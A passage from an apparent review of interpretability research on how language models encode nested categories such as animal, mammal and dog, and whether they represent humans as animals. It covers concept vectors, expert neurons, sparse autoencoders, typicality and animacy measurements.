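With plain sentences, about half the edits work in Qwen3 14B, and simple averages work slightly better than the learned map. Both kinds of edit add a fixed direction to the hidden state, so linear directions can influence this model's answers about organisms. The low score in the main experiment is probably due more to the multiple-choice task, or to how well the method fits this model, than to a lack of linear structure.

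The prompt also changes the hidden states. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured this in 23 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They put each of about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept", and into five others that direct attention to something specific, such as the word's conceptual category or the feelings it evokes. For each word, they recorded how far and in which direction its hidden state moved.

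A new context moves words in partly shared directions. Each word's movement was typically about 38 to 50 degrees away from the average direction, compared with 90 degrees for random directions. If the context added the same vector to every word, the relative positions of "dog", "cat" and "animal" would stay the same. Concrete words deviated less from the average direction than abstract ones, which suggests that context disturbs the relative positions of animal words less than those of abstract words.

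Hu and colleagues also found that these movements follow a similar pattern in different models. If "dog" and "cat" move in similar directions in one model, you can partly predict the movement of "dog" in another model from that of "cat", and such predictions did better than chance. These findings mean that a concept vector measured in one kind of sentence is an approximation when you apply it to another, though none of this tests whether the words form a hierarchy.

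### Neurons for "dog" and neurons for "animal"

Researchers can also look for nesting in individual neurons. A neuron produces one number for each token, and some neurons are reliably more active in text about a particular subject. In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) looked for such neurons in Pythia models. They had another language model write 400 sentences about each concept and compared them with 1,000 sentences about other concepts. They counted a neuron as an expert on dogs if its activity separated the dog sentences from the rest well enough.

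In Pythia 12B, 42 per cent of the neurons that were experts on all four of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" were also experts on "animal". The overlap fell to 0.6 per cent when parents were matched with unrelated words, such as "animal" with "jacket", "liver", "doctor" and "red", and to 8 per cent when they were matched with a coherent group from a random domain, such as four kinds of clothing. The second control rules out the possibility that neurons shared by any four related words tend to be experts on everything.

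The sentences could still account for some of the overlap. A story about an animal may well be about a dog, and a factual description of a dog often includes the word "animal". A neuron that responds to that word could qualify as an expert on both concepts without representing any relation between them.

The overlaps between pairs of words also don't quite fit a tree. "Dog" and "cat" shared more experts with each other than either did with "animal", and "motorcycle" and "bicycle" shared more with each other than with "vehicle". In WordNet and in Nava and Wyart's curve, by contrast, a parent is closer to its child than siblings are to one another. Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest that siblings may occur in more similar contexts.

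The researchers didn't activate the shared neurons to see what the model would write. Their result is therefore evidence that information about "dog" and "animal" overlaps inside the model, but not that the model uses this overlap when it classifies a dog.

### Why a feature for "animal" can stay silent on dogs

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated subjects, so researchers also use sparse autoencoders to look for features. A sparse autoencoder has a large dictionary of directions, one per feature, and reconstructs each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and limits either the number of active features or how strongly they are active.

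This limit causes trouble with nested categories. Take the vectors from the earlier example, in which animal was (3, 0, 0) and mammal was (3, 2, 0), and suppose that a hidden state for a mammal is (3, 2, 0). The autoencoder could reconstruct it in two ways:

- with separate features, an "animal" feature in the direction (1, 0, 0) at strength 3 and a feature for what mammals add, (0, 1, 0), at strength 2;
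- with one merged feature in the direction of (3, 2, 0), at strength √13, or about 3.6.

Both reconstructions are perfect, but training favours the merged version because it uses one feature instead of two and a total strength of 3.6 instead of 5. The "animal" feature then doesn't activate for mammals, because the mammal feature already includes the animal component. It may activate only for animals that have no feature of their own. Researchers call this feature absorption. Anyone who checks only whether the "animal" feature is active could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent dogs as animals.

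In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) used artificial data with a known structure to test how serious the problem is. The data contained 20 concepts, 11 of them top-level. Three of the top-level concepts had three children each. Two common types of autoencoder merged the children with their parents. A third type, Matryoshka, is designed to learn features at several levels of detail. It kept parents and children apart, but it distorted the relations between siblings by making their features point partly away from each other.

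Their alternative, MP-SAE, extracts features one at a time. It finds the feature that best matches the hidden state, subtracts its contribution, then repeats this on the remainder. In the example, it would choose "animal" first and subtract (3, 0, 0). The remainder, (0, 2, 0), is perpendicular to the "animal" feature, and the next step would find what mammals add. This matches the perpendicular steps in Park and colleagues' theory. But the procedure alone doesn't rule out absorption. If the dictionary contained the merged feature, the procedure would choose it first because it would match best. Whether absorption occurs therefore depends on which features the autoencoder learns when it is trained this way.

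In artificial data, Costa and colleagues' method was the only one that recovered both the levels of the hierarchy and the relations between siblings, as long as the siblings were not too similar. In models that process images or images with captions, it reconstructed hidden states more accurately with the same number of features. They report only preliminary results for language models, so we don't yet know whether the method would recover animal, mammal and dog from one.

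### Do the results extend to larger models?

None of these studies covers a frontier model of 2026. The largest model studied has 32 billion parameters, and the largest one edited to test causality has 14 billion. The methods require access to a model's internal states, which developers of closed models generally don't provide.

The trends in smaller models are hard to extrapolate to larger ones. Orhan and his colleagues found that the match with WordNet improved with size among the Pythia models but levelled off at 7 billion parameters in Llama 2. In Fedzechkina and colleagues' study, the overlap between experts matched human similarity judgments about equally well in models with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. In Sakata and colleagues' plain-sentence test, edits to organisms worked better in the larger of the two Llama models but worse in the larger of the two Qwen models.

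## Where does "human" sit among these categories?

In biology, humans are primates, and therefore mammals and animals. In everyday English, "animal" often excludes people, as it does on a "No animals" sign. Language models learn from text that contains both uses, so they could represent "human" as a kind of animal, as a separate category, or as something in between. None of the core studies was designed to measure this. Two of them, by Park and colleagues and by Nava and Wyart, took their categories from WordNet, which classifies humans both as animals and separately from them.

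### Two entries for the same creatures

WordNet 3.0 places person.n.01 directly under two broader entries, organism and causal agent (anything that produces an effect). Animal and plant are also directly under organism, so person is a sibling of animal rather than a type of animal.

A separate entry, homo.n.02, contains "homo", "man", "human being" and "human". It is directly under hominid, and the path continues up through primate, placental mammal, mammal, vertebrate, chordate and animal to organism. The shortest path from "human" to "person" therefore has nine links, because it goes up to organism and back down to person. "Human" and "dog" are only six links apart because their paths meet at placental mammal.

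Park and colleagues assign a word to a category if any entry below that category contains the word. This rule gives some odd results for people and animals.

| Word | Below animal? | Below person? | Relevant senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| human | yes | no | the species |
| man | yes | yes | the species; an adult male |
| woman | no | yes | an adult female |
| teacher | no | yes | an occupation |
| pig | yes | yes | the animal; a greedy or messy person |
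| fox | yes | yes | the animal; a sly person |
| robin | yes | no | the bird |

"Man" counts as an animal and "woman" doesn't, because English speakers long used "man" for the whole species. "Human" isn't among the words for persons. The many words with an insulting or slang use count as both animal and person. Park and colleagues illustrate the mammal category with "dog", "cats" and "Tiger", all of which also have a sense under person.

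These shared words make the vectors for animal and person more similar regardless of what the model has learned, so a fair comparison would leave them out. Suppose Gemma's vocabulary had 800 animal words and 3,000 person words, with 100 in both groups. If the word vectors were random and each concept vector were a plain average, the two concept vectors would have a cosine of 100 / √(800 × 3,000), or about 0.06, which is three times the typical cosine of two random directions in Gemma's space.

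The species entry, homo.n.02, is also too small to have its own concept vector. Park and colleagues kept only categories with at least 50 words in the vocabulary, and the few words under homo.n.02 almost certainly fall short of that, even counting plurals and capitalized forms. This leaves the question of where the word "human" lies relative to the vectors for broader categories.

### What each placement predicts

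By Theorem 4, a word's value on a category's concept vector should be 1 if the word belongs to the category and 0 if it doesn't. We can therefore state the candidate placements as numbers.

| Placement of "human" | Organism | Animal | Mammal | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A kind of mammal and nothing else | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Part of a separate branch for people | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A full member of both branches | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
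| A mixture of two senses, 30 per cent biological | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In WordNet's lists, "human" matches the top row and "man" matches the third. The theory rules out the bottom row, because it treats membership as all-or-nothing and counts a word with two senses as fully in both sets.

The values also predict how steering affects "human". Suppose adding the animal vector to the hidden state makes "dog" ten times as likely relative to "chair". Then "human" should also become ten times as likely relative to "chair" if its value is 1, about twice as likely (10^0.3) if its value is 0.3, and no more likely if its value is 0.

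The vector for "human" plausibly mixes the word's biological sense with its other senses, because the token has only one unembedding vector for all its uses. Suppose 30 per cent of the uses of "human" are biological and occur near animal words 1.4 times as often as chance predicts, while the remaining uses occur near them at the chance rate. The overall rate is then 0.3 × 1.4 + 0.7 × 1, or 1.12 times chance, so the excess over chance is 30 per cent of what it would be if every use were biological. If vectors follow such counts, as Nava and Wyart argue, "human" should have roughly a third of the value on the animal vector that its biological sense would have alone.

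People might also have a single meaning of "human" that is partly animal-like, much as a penguin is a bird but not a typical one. This would be a simpler explanation for an intermediate value, but the fixed vector can't be used to distinguish it from a mixture of two senses, because both would produce a value between 0 and 1.

WordNet places the category person two links from both plant and animal. If a model followed WordNet, its vector for person would be about equally similar to its vectors for plant and animal. A clearly higher cosine similarity with animal, after removing words like "pig" and "fox", would suggest that the model groups people with animals more than WordNet does.

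### Why the value of one word would not settle it

Computing the value of "human" on Gemma's animal vector would be easy, since the model and Park and colleagues' code are public, but interpreting that value would be harder.

The values of individual words vary widely around 0 and 1. Whitening gives the vocabulary a standard deviation of 1 along every direction, so the standard deviation of the values on a concept vector is 1 divided by the vector's length. We can estimate that length from the steering table, where moving from plant to animal changed the log odds by 5.13. If the two vectors are about equally long and at right angles, each has a length of 5.13 / √2, or about 3.6. The values of arbitrary words then have a standard deviation of about 0.28, so a value of 0.3 for "human" would be within the normal range for words unrelated to animals.

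Averaging over many words for people would reduce this noise. If the deviations of 50 words were independent, the uncertainty in their average would be about 0.28 / √50, or 0.04. But most of these words would name occupations and family roles, so the result would describe people in general and might not hold for "human".

A second problem is that "human" and "man" are on WordNet's list of animal words, so their own vectors are part of the average used to estimate the animal vector. A typical whitened word vector has a squared length of 2,048. In a plain average of 500 words, it contributes 2,048 / 500, or about 4.1, to its own dot product with the average. Dividing by the squared length of the animal vector, about 13, gives 0.3. "Man" could therefore appear considerably more animal-like than "woman" just because WordNet lists "man" under animal but not "woman". You could avoid this by estimating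 the vector without any words for humans and then applying it to them.

Zero is also a questionable baseline because it corresponds to the average token in Gemma's vocabulary, which includes word fragments, code and words from many languages. Animal words are also English nouns, and part of the animal vector may represent that, in which case "teacher" and even "chair" would have positive values on it. Comparing "human" with other English nouns of similar frequency would be more useful.

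"Human" is often an adjective, as in "human rights" and "human body", so it represents the nouns poorly. A low value could mean that the model separates people from animals, or just that it separates adjectives from nouns. "Humans" is only a noun, so comparing the two forms would show how much grammar contributes.

### Could context separate the two senses?

Hidden states depend on the surrounding text, so they could represent the biological sense of "human" in one sentence and the social sense in another. In a model that reads from left to right, the hidden state at "human" can contain information only about the text up to that point. That hidden state is therefore the same in "human anatomy" and "human rights" if the same text precedes both phrases, so they can't serve as examples of the two senses.

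If you read the hidden state at "human", the clue to the word's meaning therefore has to come before it, as in "Like the chimpanzee, the human" and "Under the treaty, every human". You could also keep "human anatomy" and "human rights" and read the hidden state at "anatomy" and "rights", but then it is hard to tell information about "human" from information about the word that follows it.

A reasonable test would train a probe to separate words such as "dog", "robin" and "trout" from words such as "teacher", "lawyer" and "nurse", in both biological and legal sentences. Researchers would then apply the probe to "human", which was not in its training data. If "human" has two senses, the probe's output should be close to that for the animals in the biological sentence and close to that for the people in the legal one. If it has a single intermediate meaning, the output should be about the same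 in both.

The sentence itself could move every reading, as Hu and colleagues found that a change of context moves many words in partly the same direction. So the test needs "teacher" and "dog" in both sentences too. Take a scale on which 1 means animal and 0 means person, with these invented readings:

| Word | Biological sentence | Legal sentence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| human | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
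| teacher | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| dog | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The sentences account for a difference of 0.2, because they affect "teacher" and "dog" equally. The remaining 0.3 would be specific to "human" and would support the idea of two senses.

A successful probe still wouldn't show that the model uses the distinction. To test this, researchers could edit the hidden state of "human" in the legal sentence, subtracting the direction for people and adding the one for animals. If the model uses the distinction, words about habitat or diet should become more probable in the continuation relative to words about dignity or consent. Applying the same edit to "teacher" would test whether it works on words for people in general.

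Asking the model "Are humans animals?" would not replace this test. The correct answer appears in many textbooks, so a model can learn to reproduce it regardless of where "human" lies relative to "dog". A correct answer would show that the model can state the fact, but not that it treats people and animals alike when it isn't asked about this.

### People in the studies of word vectors

Park and colleagues included categories of people. The largest effect in their steering table is for moving from scientist to contestant, both of which are under person in WordNet. So Gemma's vectors distinguish between kinds of people. But this comparison doesn't show whether the vectors for people are near those for animals, because it involves only people.

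The grid of cosines for all 593 noun categories should include a cell for person and animal, since person has far more than 50 words. But the paper doesn't single out that cell, and its close-up covers only the categories below animal, which don't include person. The paper also tests the right angles with one parent per category. Person has two parents, organism and causal agent, so the test covers the step to person from only one of them. The choice of parent could matter, since being an organism and being an agent are quite different properties.

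Nava and Wyart removed more of the ambiguity in advance by requiring each word to have a single unambiguous sense among the candidates and giving it a single parent, chosen so that words lie as deep in the tree as possible. "Person" is six links below the top of WordNet through "organism" but only three through "causal agent", so this rule selects "organism". The ambiguity filter can't have removed every word with several WordNet senses, because the example tree includes "plant" and "bird". "Man" may therefore have survived too, but it would have just one place in the tree, either with the animals or with the people. Giving each word one place is a sensible way to test a theory about trees, but the test then can't show what happens to a word that belongs in two.

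Some of their co-occurrence curve's predictions about people look wrong. "Person" is two links from "animal" in WordNet, so the curve predicts that the two words appear near each other about 18 per cent more often than chance. "Human" is seven links from "animal", and the predicted excess is only about 0.03 per cent. The tree in their experiments leaves out some intermediate words, which may shorten this path, but even at four links the excess would be only about 1.4 per cent. I expect "human" to be more strongly associated with "animal" than "person" is in Wikipedia, where phrases such as "humans and other animals" must be common. The curve also predicts almost no association between "human" and "person", which are nine links apart.

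These failures, if real, wouldn't refute the theory, which predicts that vectors follow word counts and uses WordNet distances only to approximate the average count. WordNet may approximate the counts poorly for "human". If so, a model's vector for "human" should agree with the counts and disagree with WordNet. Checking this would be a more informative test than using another tree on which the counts and WordNet agree.

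### People and organisms inside the network

Sakata and colleagues treat persons and organisms as separate domains, each with its own tree. They had GPT-5 propose candidates for the person domain and kept only entries that exist in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The person tree contains 224 named people in 35 occupations and six broader groups. For example, Lionel Messi comes under soccer player, which comes under athlete.

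The next table compares the two domains on examples that all four models had answered correctly. Accuracy again refers to reading the parent from the hidden state, and causality refers to changing the model's answer.

| Model | Accuracy: persons | Accuracy: organisms | Causality: persons | Causality: organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
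| Qwen3 8B | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

Persons score higher than organisms in every model on both measures. They also score higher in every model on causality with plain sentences such as "X is a", at 0.77 to 0.92 compared with 0.47 to 0.80 for organisms. Part of the gap in accuracy probably arises because there are fewer occupations than biological groups to choose from. Occupations may also be easier because text about a famous person mentions their job much more often than text about panthers mentions Carnivora.

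For the question about "human", the more relevant result is how much the maps for different domains have in common. To compare two maps, Sakata and colleagues found the r perpendicular directions that each one transmits most strongly. With V_A and V_B for the matrices that hold these directions for domains A and B, the overlap is

overlap(A, B) = |V_Aᵀ V_B|² / r,

where the bars denote the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The formula takes each direction from A, calculates the share of its squared length that lies in the subspace for B, and averages these shares. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. For two random subspaces with 160 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B, it would average 160 / 4,096, or about 0.04.

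Heat maps show the results for every pair of domains in each model, but the text describes only the general drop between domains and doesn't discuss persons and organisms as a pair.

That drop does not by itself show a boundary between humans and animals, because the maps for locations and research topics also differ from the map for organisms. A better test is whether the map for persons overlaps more with the map for organisms than with the map for locations. A clearly higher overlap would suggest that the model uses some shared information about living things.

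Even that comparison would mix several differences. It would compare individuals with proper names to kinds with common names. The trees also sort by different principles, since a person's occupation can change but a panther's membership in Carnivora can't. Racehorses would be a useful control, because they are animals with proper names and careers. If the map for persons worked better on Secretariat and Seabiscuit than on "panther" and "dolphin", the division would be between individuals and kinds and would have little to do with being human.

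The person tree also doesn't cover whether a person is an animal. Its top categories are groups such as athlete, so Messi's place in it is compatible with any of the placements above. A more direct experiment would apply the organism maps to "human" and "Lionel Messi" and check whether they select "mammal". The maps already exist, so this would take little extra work. A single wrong answer would be weak evidence, because the same method placed the dolphin among the fish.

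### Predicting the answer from word counts

The co-occurrence account offers a way to estimate the position of "human" without a language model. In vectors fitted to word counts, the dot product of two words is approximately their co-occurrence score. If the animal vector is the average over all animal words, the value of "human" on it is then

value = (average score of "human" with animal words) / (average score of animal words with one another).

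For example, if animal words had an average score of 0.05 with one another and "human" had an average score of 0.02 with them, the value of "human" on the animal vector would be 0.4. Replacing the animal words with words for people, such as "teacher" and "child", gives its value on the person vector. The formula applies to vectors without whitening, so the numbers would not exactly match Park and colleagues' measurements, but the words might rank in the same order.

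Nava and Wyart built the necessary table of counts from Wikipedia, but they report averages by distance in WordNet and give no separate figures for "human". The direction of the effect is therefore hard to guess. The word appears near "mouse" and "rat" in medical text, because researchers test drugs on animals before people, and near "rights" and "dignity" in legal and political text. A model trained mostly on biomedical papers might place "human" closer to the animals than one trained on news.

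Counts of nearby words also don't reflect what a sentence claims. "Humans are animals" and "humans are not animals" contain the same two nouns at almost the same distance, so both raise the score for that pair. Much of the text that separates people from animals mentions them together. If models do inherit their geometry from such counts, texts on both sides of the long argument over whether humans are animals will have moved the two words closer together.

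One could test this by adding invented words to the training text, as Sobotka and colleagues did with made-up entities. Some sentences would include one invented creature among the animals, and others would contrast a second creature with them. The other words in the two sets of sentences would match as closely as possible. If the two names were equally close to the animals after training, co-occurrence would explain their position. If the contrasted one were further away, the model would have learned something from the sentences that co-occurrence counts don't capture.

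## Is the line between humans and other animals sharp or graded?

Even if we knew the average position of words for people and of words for animals, we wouldn't know how cleanly a model separates the two groups. The line could be sharp, like the one between odd and even numbers, or graded, like the one between short and tall people.

### What a sharp line would look like

Words can be scored along a direction that runs from animal words to words for people, scaled so that the average animal word scores 0 and the average word for a person scores 1. The line is sharp if nearly all words score close to 0 or 1, and graded if many fall in between and the scores form a continuum. A simple measure is the gap, the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within each group. If both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, the gap determines what share of words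 fall on the wrong side of the midpoint.

| Gap in standard deviations | Words on the wrong side |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 4 | 2% |
| 6 | 0.1% |

The gap also depends on which words you test. A list of words like "dog", "horse", "teacher" and "lawyer" will make the line look sharp because it contains nothing that could fall in between. The list needs borderline words such as "chimpanzee", "hominid" and "Neanderthal". It also needs words that weren't used to find the direction, since even nonsense categories look separate when tested only on the words used to find it.

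A gap between people and animals along one direction does not rule out a gradient along another. A model could separate the two sharply and still spread both along a direction that runs from lifeless to alive.

### Equal members and better members

In the exact theory of Park and colleagues, every category has a sharp boundary and all its members belong to it equally. But people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, which psychologists call a difference in typicality.

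Typicality contradicts equal membership, but it doesn't rule out a sharp boundary. The table shows invented values on a bird vector for three cases.

| Word | Exact theory | Graded inside, sharp edge | Graded throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| penguin | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| bat | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| chair | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, penguins are poor examples of birds but still far from bats. The theory requires that steering toward "bird" leave the odds of "robin" against "penguin" unchanged, but here they would change. A push that makes a word with a value of 1 ten times as likely would make "robin" about 16 times as likely and "penguin" about six times, raising the odds of "robin" against "penguin" by a factor of 2.5.

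The steering table gives a rough estimate of how much members of a category differ in Gemma. The change from plant to animal was 5.13 ± 1.17, and the 1.17 includes variation among both the plant words and the animal words. If the two groups vary equally, each has a standard deviation of 1.17 / √2, or 0.83, which is 16 per cent of the distance between the groups. On a scale with plants at 0 and animals at 1, about two-thirds of animal words would fall between 0.84 and 1.16. The boundary between plants and animals is therefore very sharp, with the groups 6.2 standard deviations apart.

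Both figures make the model look better than it is, because the words in the table also helped to determine the vectors. New words would probably show a smaller gap and a larger spread. Some of that spread may also be unrelated to typicality, since rare words, plurals and words with a second meaning could all deviate from 1. To test this, you would have to compare the values for hundreds of words with people's typicality ratings, checking, for example, whether "robin" has a higher value than "penguin".

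### Do models know which birds are good birds?

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison with a different measure in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They digitized three classic psychology datasets from the 1970s, with a total of 1,049 items in 34 categories. They then compared people's ratings with the vectors of more than 40 models, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters.

The first test was of category boundaries. Using only the models' vectors, a clustering algorithm divided the items into as many groups as there were human categories. Agreement with the human categories was about 0.55 in each model's best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters that processes text in both directions, scored 0.60, higher than many models a hundred times its size. Even word2vec came close to modern models.

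To measure typicality, they calculated the cosine between the vectors for each item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird", and compared the ranking with people's ratings. Using the fixed vectors at a model's input, the rank correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models that predict the next word, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The layers that best separated the categories matched people's ratings even less closely.

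The low correlation is consistent with the exact theory, under which a model would treat all birds alike, but it doesn't show that the values are equal. They could vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to how typical people find a bird, and the spread in Gemma suggests that they do.

The cosine with a category's name is also a crude measure because it relies on a single word, such as "bird", that has uses of its own. Park and colleagues instead estimate the bird vector from all the words for birds in the vocabulary. Fedzechkina and colleagues found that the choice of measure matters a lot when predicting how similar people find two words. In the largest Pythia model, overlap between expert neurons correlated at 0.79 with human similarity judgments, close to the 0.84 correlation between different people's judgments. For cosines between final-layer word vectors, the correlation never exceeded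 0.25 in any of their models. A weak cosine result may therefore reflect the limits of the measure more than the model's representations.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, found much more graded structure when they used descriptions instead of single words. They gave Llama 3 70B a description such as "Earth's natural satellite", preceded by a few examples of descriptions matched with words, and took the hidden state from which the model predicts "moon". Using a description avoids the ambiguity of words like "bat". Assigning each concept to the category with the nearest average representation matched the human label in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 78 per cent for an older set of word vectors.

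They then used these hidden states to predict people's ratings of features such as an animal's speed or size. Across 52 combinations of a category and a feature, the median correlation was 0.82. Such features can contribute to typicality. For example, people call robins typical birds partly because of their size and because they fly and sing. Llama 3 70B therefore seems to represent at least some of the information needed for a human-like typicality judgment, but the ratings test doesn't show that it combines this information into a single scale from typical birds to atypical ones.

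Shani and colleagues conclude more broadly that models compress categories more efficiently than people do and lose nuance as a result. Part of their evidence is that clusters computed from a model's vectors score better than human categories on a measure that combines simplicity with tightness. But the clustering algorithm makes clusters as tight as possible in the same vector space, so its clusters have a built-in advantage over categories that people formed for other purposes.

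### The penguin, the bat and the dolphin

Values between 0 and 1 can arise in several ways, and these three animals illustrate the difference.

A penguin is a bird, though not a typical one. If its value on the bird vector is low, that is probably because text about penguins rarely mentions nests, trees or song. Bats aren't birds, but the psychologist Eleanor Rosch included "bat" among the birds in her 1973 study, where it ranked as a poor example. A model's value for "bat" could be above 0 because bats fly, but it is harder to interpret because the word also refers to baseball bats. Dolphins are mammals that resemble fish, and Sakata and colleagues' linear reading placed the dolphin among the fish.

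One of the datasets that Shani and colleagues digitized could help distinguish these cases. In 1978, Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg collected ratings of how typical items were of a category and, separately, of how certain people were that the items belonged to it. A penguin should be rated low on typicality as a bird but high on certainty. If a model's values followed the certainty ratings, the category would have something like a boundary, with some members inside it more typical than others. Membership would be a matter of degree if the values followed typicality alone.

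A language model might represent "human" as an atypical animal, much as a penguin is an atypical bird. Or it might represent "human" as a borderline case, since many people would hesitate to call a human an animal despite the biology. A value of 0.5 on the animal vector would fit either description.

### Who counts as more alive?

Another way to compare humans with animals is to put both on a scale of animacy, the degree to which something is treated as alive, sentient or able to act. Many languages have different grammatical rules for nouns depending on what they refer to, and linguists have combined these patterns into the usual scale, which has the speaker at the top, followed by the person addressed, other people, animals and things.

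Grammar can separate humans from other animals sharply or by degrees. In one dialect of Wambaya, an Australian language, the plural ending is -man for people and -ma for other animate beings. English speakers only tend to prefer "John's book" to "the book of John", and this preference is weaker for less animate owners.

People who rate words directly for animacy don't put humans first. *Embedding derived animacy rankings offer insights into the sources of grammatical animacy* (Li, 2025) summarizes two such studies. In the first, 126 students rated 72 nouns on a 100-point scale. "Dog", "cow", "baby" and "mother" all averaged above 95, while "teacher" and "queen" averaged about 90, level with "worm" and "fly". In the second, 1,500 people rated 1,200 nouns, and mammals and birds scored higher than humans on being alive and being able to reproduce. The differences are small and close to the top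 of the scale, so these ratings suggest rough equality more than a ranking.

### Measuring animacy by projection

Li tested which of the two orders appears in language models, using semantic projection. In this method, you choose two groups of words at opposite poles of a property, draw a line between their averages and see where other words fall along it. For size, the poles could be words like "tiny" and "huge". With p for the average vector at one pole, q for the average at the other and w for the vector of the word to be measured, the score is

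score(w) = w · (p − q) / |p − q|.

Earlier work had shown that such scores correlate with human ratings for 17 properties, but animacy was not among them. Li used about 50 common nouns each for animals, people and objects such as "rock" and "lake", with the animals and the objects as the two ends of the scale. For each word, she averaged the hidden states from up to 30 English sentences. She did this for every layer of BERT and GPT-2, which are old and small by current standards.

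The groups ranked in the order animals, humans, objects in every layer of BERT and in all but the last layer of GPT-2. Pronouns such as "I" and "she" mostly scored lower than nouns for people. Li concludes that the vectors agree with human ratings and contradict the order in grammar. But she compared only the order of the groups and did not compute a correlation with the ratings of individual words.

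Her averages and standard deviations also make it possible to estimate how sharp the separation is. The next table puts objects at 0 and animals at 1 and shows where people fall. It also gives the gap between people and animals. (Li's table for BERT contains negative standard deviations, evidently because two columns are swapped, and the figures here correct for that.)

| Layer | BERT: position of people | BERT: gap | GPT-2: position of people | GPT-2: gap |
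|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 2.7 | 0.60 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| 11 | 0.57 | 2.9 | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 3.3 | −0.03 | 2.2 |

In BERT, people form a fairly distinct group a little over halfway from objects to animals. In the middle layers of GPT-2, the groups overlap almost completely, but this probably isn't evidence that the category is graded. The scores there vary so much that even animals and objects are less than one standard deviation apart in layer 6. In these layers, the first token of a text has a hidden state with an unusually large norm, so a word that begins even a few sentences can get an extreme score. That would also explain why "I", which often begins a sentence, scored as the most animate word in layers 3 to 11.

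### The choice of poles decides who comes first

The ranking of animals above humans has a simpler explanation than human-like perception. Suppose a model represents three things about each word, namely whether it names something alive, whether it names an animal in the everyday sense, and whether it names a person:

- dog (1, 1, 0)
- teacher (1, 0, 1)
- rock (0, 0, 0)

The dog and the teacher are equally alive, but they score differently on the line from objects to animals. That line points along (1, 1, 0), so before dividing by its length, the dog scores 2, the teacher 1 and the rock 0. The teacher is halfway between the rock and the dog because the score counts being an animal as well as being alive. On a line from objects to people, the dog is halfway and the teacher is at the top.

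Li's figure of about 0.6 for people is close to what we would expect from this example if a model represented humans and animals as equally alive. It fits the ratings less well, since raters placed "teacher" only a few points below "dog" on a 100-point scale. The mismatch also appears in the last layer of GPT-2, where people score no higher than rocks and lakes, so the line seems to measure little more than whether a word names an animal.

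The animal words have a further advantage because they helped to define the line, while the words for people did not. But the choice of poles is the bigger problem. It would be easy to repeat the analysis with poles that favour neither group, such as "living" and "lifeless", or with animals and people together at one end. Until someone does this, we can't tell from Li's result whether models represent humans as more or less alive than animals. The choice of poles also weakens her argument that, because ordinary text doesn't put humans first, grammar must draw on an innate bias.

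### A human end of the scale or a human category?

This evidence could mean that models place humans at one end of a continuum, with apes and pets nearby and insects further away. Or it could mean that models have a separate category for people, and that no animal comes close to it, however clever or familiar.

The graded reading has some general support. Members of Gemma's categories don't all belong to exactly the same degree, and Saxe and colleagues' theory of learning also gives reason to expect degrees. Apes and dogs surely share more contexts with people in Wikipedia and novels than worms do, so a co-occurrence account predicts that they will be closer to people. But this expectation is about animals in general, and none of the studies reports how close individual species are to "human".

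The gaps in BERT, which range from about 2.5 to 4 standard deviations, are the best available numerical evidence that humans form a separate category. Two distinct groups would be expected to produce such gaps, but a continuum could too if the words from its middle were missing. Li selected typical members and left out "human being" to keep the groups apart, and the nearest thing to a borderline case on her list is "monkey".

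Xu and colleagues report that in a two-dimensional picture of Llama's concepts, human body parts lie closer to man-made objects than non-human animals do. This is weak evidence for a human category, because a hand isn't a person and often appears in text with gloves and tools. The method used to make the picture also preserves which points are neighbours better than the distances between clusters.

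Both readings can be true of the same model. In the example with the dog and the teacher, people and animals are equally far from rocks in the direction of being alive, but the direction (0, −1, 1) separates them from each other completely. If borderline words such as "Neanderthal" and "chimpanzee" filled the gap between people and animals along that direction, this would favour the graded reading. A sharp line would be favoured if "Neanderthal" fell with the people, "chimpanzee" fell with the animals, and hardly any words fell in between.

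### Do models treat humans as animals in their answers?

A model could separate humans from other animals sharply in its output but not in its vectors, or the reverse. The nearest published evidence concerns moral judgements. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) presented 17 models from early 2025 or earlier with statements that favour humans over animals, or some animals over others, because of their species. On average, the models classified 86 per cent of the statements as speciesist but only 34 per cent as morally wrong.

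The first figure is hard to interpret, because all the statements in the test were speciesist and a model that always said so would have scored 100 per cent. The second shows that the models mostly accept treating animals differently. This doesn't show whether they count humans as animals, since most people who eat meat would also agree that humans are mammals. The moral judgments also depended on what the animals were used for. Models condemned using animals for fur in 49 per cent of cases, but for meat in only 28 per cent.

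The two kinds of judgment can move in opposite directions. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 was 11 per cent worse than the company's chat model V3 at recognizing speciesism, but showed 8 per cent more moral consideration for animals. So you can't infer how a model classifies animals from its moral attitude toward them.

A more direct test would compare what a model infers from different general statements about animals. It should infer from "All animals need this enzyme" that teachers need it, but not from "No animals are allowed in this restaurant" that the waiters have to leave. If it gets both right, its inferences match how English speakers use the word "animal", but its answers would change between the two contexts even if its underlying category didn't.

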